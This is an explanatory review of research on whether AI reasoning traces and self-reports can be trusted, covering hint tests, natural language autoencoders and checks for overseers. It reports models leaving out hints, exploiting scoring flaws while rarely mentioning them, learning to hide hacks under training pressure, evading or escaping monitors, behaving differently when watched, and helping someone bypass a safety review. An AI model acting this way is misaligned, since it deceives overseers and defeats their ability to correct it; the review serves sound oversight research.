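A chain of thought is faithful if it matches what led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, asking it again with a planted hint that points to one of the options, and keeping the cases in which the model switches to that option. The hint must have caused these switches, apart from a few that would have happened by chance. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, it has left out a cause of the answer.

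Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of reasoning problem, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

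Those models reasoned in writing only because the prompt told them to. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and this seems to make their stated reasoning more faithful. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 acknowledged an influential hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found lower rates, 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 20-point gap between the two R1 results shows that even one model has no single rate of leaving out its reasons.

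Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought.

Hints may exaggerate the problem, though. A model doesn't need to work anything out to follow a suggestion that the answer is C, so it can use the hint without writing about it. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, and the final answer often stayed the same. In those cases the model did not need the text to reach its answer. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested models on harmful tasks that were too hard to do without writing down their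 reasoning. The models could hide their intentions from a monitor only with substantial help, such as a detailed strategy written by a person.

Hint tests could also make models look better than they are. Mayne and colleagues point out that as models get better at resisting hints, the tests find fewer failures, whether or not the models have become more open about their reasons. Progress on hints may also not carry over to ordinary questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that produced a gain of 35 points with planted hints but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues also applied their own search for unexpected behaviour to reasoning models and found many cases whose cause was hard to predict even with access to the chain of thought.

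### Models that need to write less

The result from Emmons and colleagues is reassuring only for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there are now fewer of these. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that in AISI's tests, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

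AISI also told models to leave particular things out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

Earlier work by OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when they were told that someone was monitoring them. That finding may have been too narrow a basis for confidence. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its reasoning text. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

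### When training penalises what a model writes

Google has published an example of training that made a chain of thought less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's chain of thought. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google did not use the run for any production model. The details are in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes.

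During training, the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse.

As a rough estimate, suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen about fourfold, from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. On this assumption, the drop in suspicious words came more from the model writing less about each hack it mentioned than from its mentioning fewer hacks.

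Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that scored the model could not see its reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so its reasoning remained worth reading. But the overseer could no longer take the lack of a mention as a good sign that the model hadn't hacked, and Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

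Choice blindness experiments have no real equivalent of this, because nobody had trained the participants to keep quiet about a swap.

### Natural language autoencoders

An overseer who doubts what a model writes could try reading its activations instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a way to turn them into English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h from a single layer and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to work out the original vector. If its attempt is ĥ, training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error,

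‖h − ĥ‖²

The method takes this indirect route because nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there is no answer to train on. Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

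This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people can't read. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that the model had read so far. They then penalised it for departing from that style.

The autoencoder's descriptions have been useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

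In the terms used for human studies, the verbaliser is an outside observer because it is a separate model from the one it describes, but it has access to an internal state that ordinary observers can't see. It can also confabulate. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions rather than relying on single claims.

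### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high reconstruction score is no evidence that a description explains an activation. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists words the activation occurs with, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second gives its role: the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second would not affect the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if the new words happened to change the reconstructed vector. They compare this to a witness's description of a suspect, which may be good enough for the police to find him but contain nothing about what he did that night.

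Some of the developers' own results support the argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did the most damage, but removing false claims that were close to the topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones, so a false claim can raise the score if it is nearly on topic. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The claims tested were all about the text the model had read, and claims about what the model was doing with that text are much harder to check.

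A defender could point to experiments in which researchers edited a description and used the edit to change the model's behaviour. In one, Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description from a rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model no longer ended on "rabbit", and in those cases it usually ended on "mouse" or "house". In another test, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description changed which answers the model gave.

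Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show the activation influences the output, but deny that this makes the description of its role correct. An activation that the verbaliser calls the model's *belief* about rewards might just be a record of the instructions, and a belief and a record would both respond to the same edit. This seems right, but they object to treating reconstruction as proof, not to using the tool. The couplet experiment properly tests the claim that the model was planning a rhyme, because the test could have failed.

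Karvonen and colleagues, who include three of the autoencoder's developers, tested whether such descriptions help anyone predict behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 again predicted whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Neither a natural language autoencoder nor two other tools for reading activations improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both what the researchers edited and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

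The same kind of tool had done well in an earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where it helped an AI investigator find the root cause of bad behaviour in a deliberately misaligned model. The results may differ because that investigator needed to notice something strange, and a list of what a model is representing helps with that. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing which item on the list affects the model's behaviour.

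The claims overseers care about most are also the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being in a test more often during tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Some internal state evidently varies between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts", and a reader who takes this literally could mistake a description for the model's own admission that it suspected a test.

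### What a "yes" and a "no" are worth

Even a self-report that depends on the right internal state may be useful in only one direction. Suppose an overseer asks a model whether it suspects that it is in a test. Imagine that it really does in 10% of cases, that it admits this in 20% of those, and that it wrongly claims a suspicion in 1% of the rest. In 1,000 conversations, 100 would involve a real suspicion, and the model would report 20 of them. It would also give 9 false reports in the other 900. The probability that a "yes" is true is

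20 / (20 + 9) ≈ 69%

The model would answer "no" in the remaining 971 conversations, 80 of which would involve a suspicion:

80 / (80 + 891) ≈ 8%

An admission therefore raises the overseer's probability estimate from 10% to 69%, while a denial lowers it only to 8%.

These numbers are illustrative, but they resemble the best early results with concept injection, in which a model detected about a fifth of injections and gave no false reports in 100 trials. With so few trials, the true rate of false reports could still be about 3%. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the answers.

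| | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 69% | 8% |
| State present in 1% of cases, not 10% | 17% | 0.8% |
| False reports in 3% of the other cases, not 1% | 43% | 8% |
| Model admits the state 5% of the time, not 20% | 36% | 10% |

If a state is rare, most of the model's admissions of it would be false alarms, even though the model was no less accurate than before. Similarly, if the police often put innocent suspects in line-ups, a larger share of identifications will be wrong, however good the witnesses are.

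Asking several times may not help, because copies of one model tend to share their errors. If ten copies all answered "no" and their errors were independent, the probability of a suspicion would fall to about 1.3%. But if all ten miss the same 80 suspicions in every 100, the probability stays at 8%.

### Why laboratory rates may not transfer

The 20% and the 1% would have to come from experiments, where researchers know which state is present because they put it there. A real suspicion might be harder to detect than an injected concept because it builds up more gradually, or easier to detect because the model has had practice with it. We can't tell from laboratory results which is the case.

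The model also has no incentive to hide that someone has injected "bread", but it might have learned to hide a shortcut because admitting one can reduce its reward. The last row of the table shows what happens if this makes the model a quarter as likely to admit the state. Concealment would probably affect exactly the states that an overseer asks about, so the rate at which a model reports harmless concepts in the laboratory could greatly overstate how often it would report harmful intentions. Training a model to confess, on the other hand, could raise the rate of false reports as well as true ones.

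A model may also behave differently when it recognises an experiment. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found that models sometimes changed their performance depending on whether someone was monitoring them. A rate from an obvious test might then describe only how the model reports its states during tests.

### Checks for each kind of report

The most direct way to check a model's explanation is to remove the stated cause and see whether the behaviour stops. In one case studied by Karvonen and colleagues, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the researchers traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". If the model had blamed something else, such as the employee's job title, an overseer could have changed the title and run the prompt again. A full investigation involved 5 to 15 edits, with 30 responses to each prompt, and cost about $1 to $2, which is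 too expensive for every response but affordable after a serious incident.

Mayne and colleagues checked which details had been edited when an explanation misled every predictor. When the models were judging people's incomes, this happened about 1.4 times as often if education had changed and 1.25 times as often if occupation had. Changes in sex, race or age made no difference. Overseers who edit only those traits, to look for hidden social bias, could therefore miss most of the misleading explanations, which seem to come from the models' difficulty in describing how the main factors combine.

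If the overseer can't repeat the situation, they may be able to settle some points by checking the log of what the agent did. It also helps to give the same log to a second model and ask why the agent acted as it did. If the two explanations match, the agent's may still be right, but it is not evidence that the agent knows more about its reasons than an observer could infer from the log.

An overseer can check a model's stated confidence against an independent record, in this case questions of the same type with known answers. These show whether the model is calibrated and whether its own confidence predicts its accuracy better than the average confidence of several models does. If it doesn't, the average is the better one to use. A simple intervention is to remove a document the model needs. Its confidence should fall by about as much as its accuracy does.

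When a model forecasts its own conduct, an overseer can use Blandfort and Pawar's comparison and ask a fresh copy of the model the same question about AI agents in general. If the two answers are equally accurate, the self-forecast has added nothing specific to the model. If the answer about itself is merely more flattering, as it tended to be in their study, the overseer should lean towards the general one. Trial runs provide an independent record for checking both answers, but they are weak evidence about rare behaviour. A model that behaves well in 300 trials could still misbehave about 1% of the time.

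An overseer can compare a model's chain of thought with its actions. If the model wrote that it would run the tests but the log shows that it edited them, the chain of thought is not an accurate record of what it did. Planting hints gives a rough idea of how much a model leaves out, and changing a step in the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on that step. An overseer should also ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the text, including by accident. A second model that reads only the actions provides another check. This check also has limits, since AISI found that recent models more often escaped simulated restrictions without alerting such a monitor.

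Claims about a model's internal states need to be tested by intervening on the states themselves, whether the claims come from the model or from an autoencoder. Šekrst and Geld suggest separating the part of a description that identifies a state from the part about what the state does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. They also suggest measuring how often a tool invents details that people can check, and using that rate as the minimum error rate for claims that people can't check. For instance, if 15% of a tool's statements about the text are false, an overseer should not assume that fewer than 15% of its statements about the model's intentions are false.

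How much an overseer needs to check a model's self-report depends on how they will use it. An admission of a problem can justify a closer look before anyone has confirmed it, because investigating a false alarm usually takes little effort. A denial would have to be far more reliable to justify skipping an inspection or giving the model more freedom.
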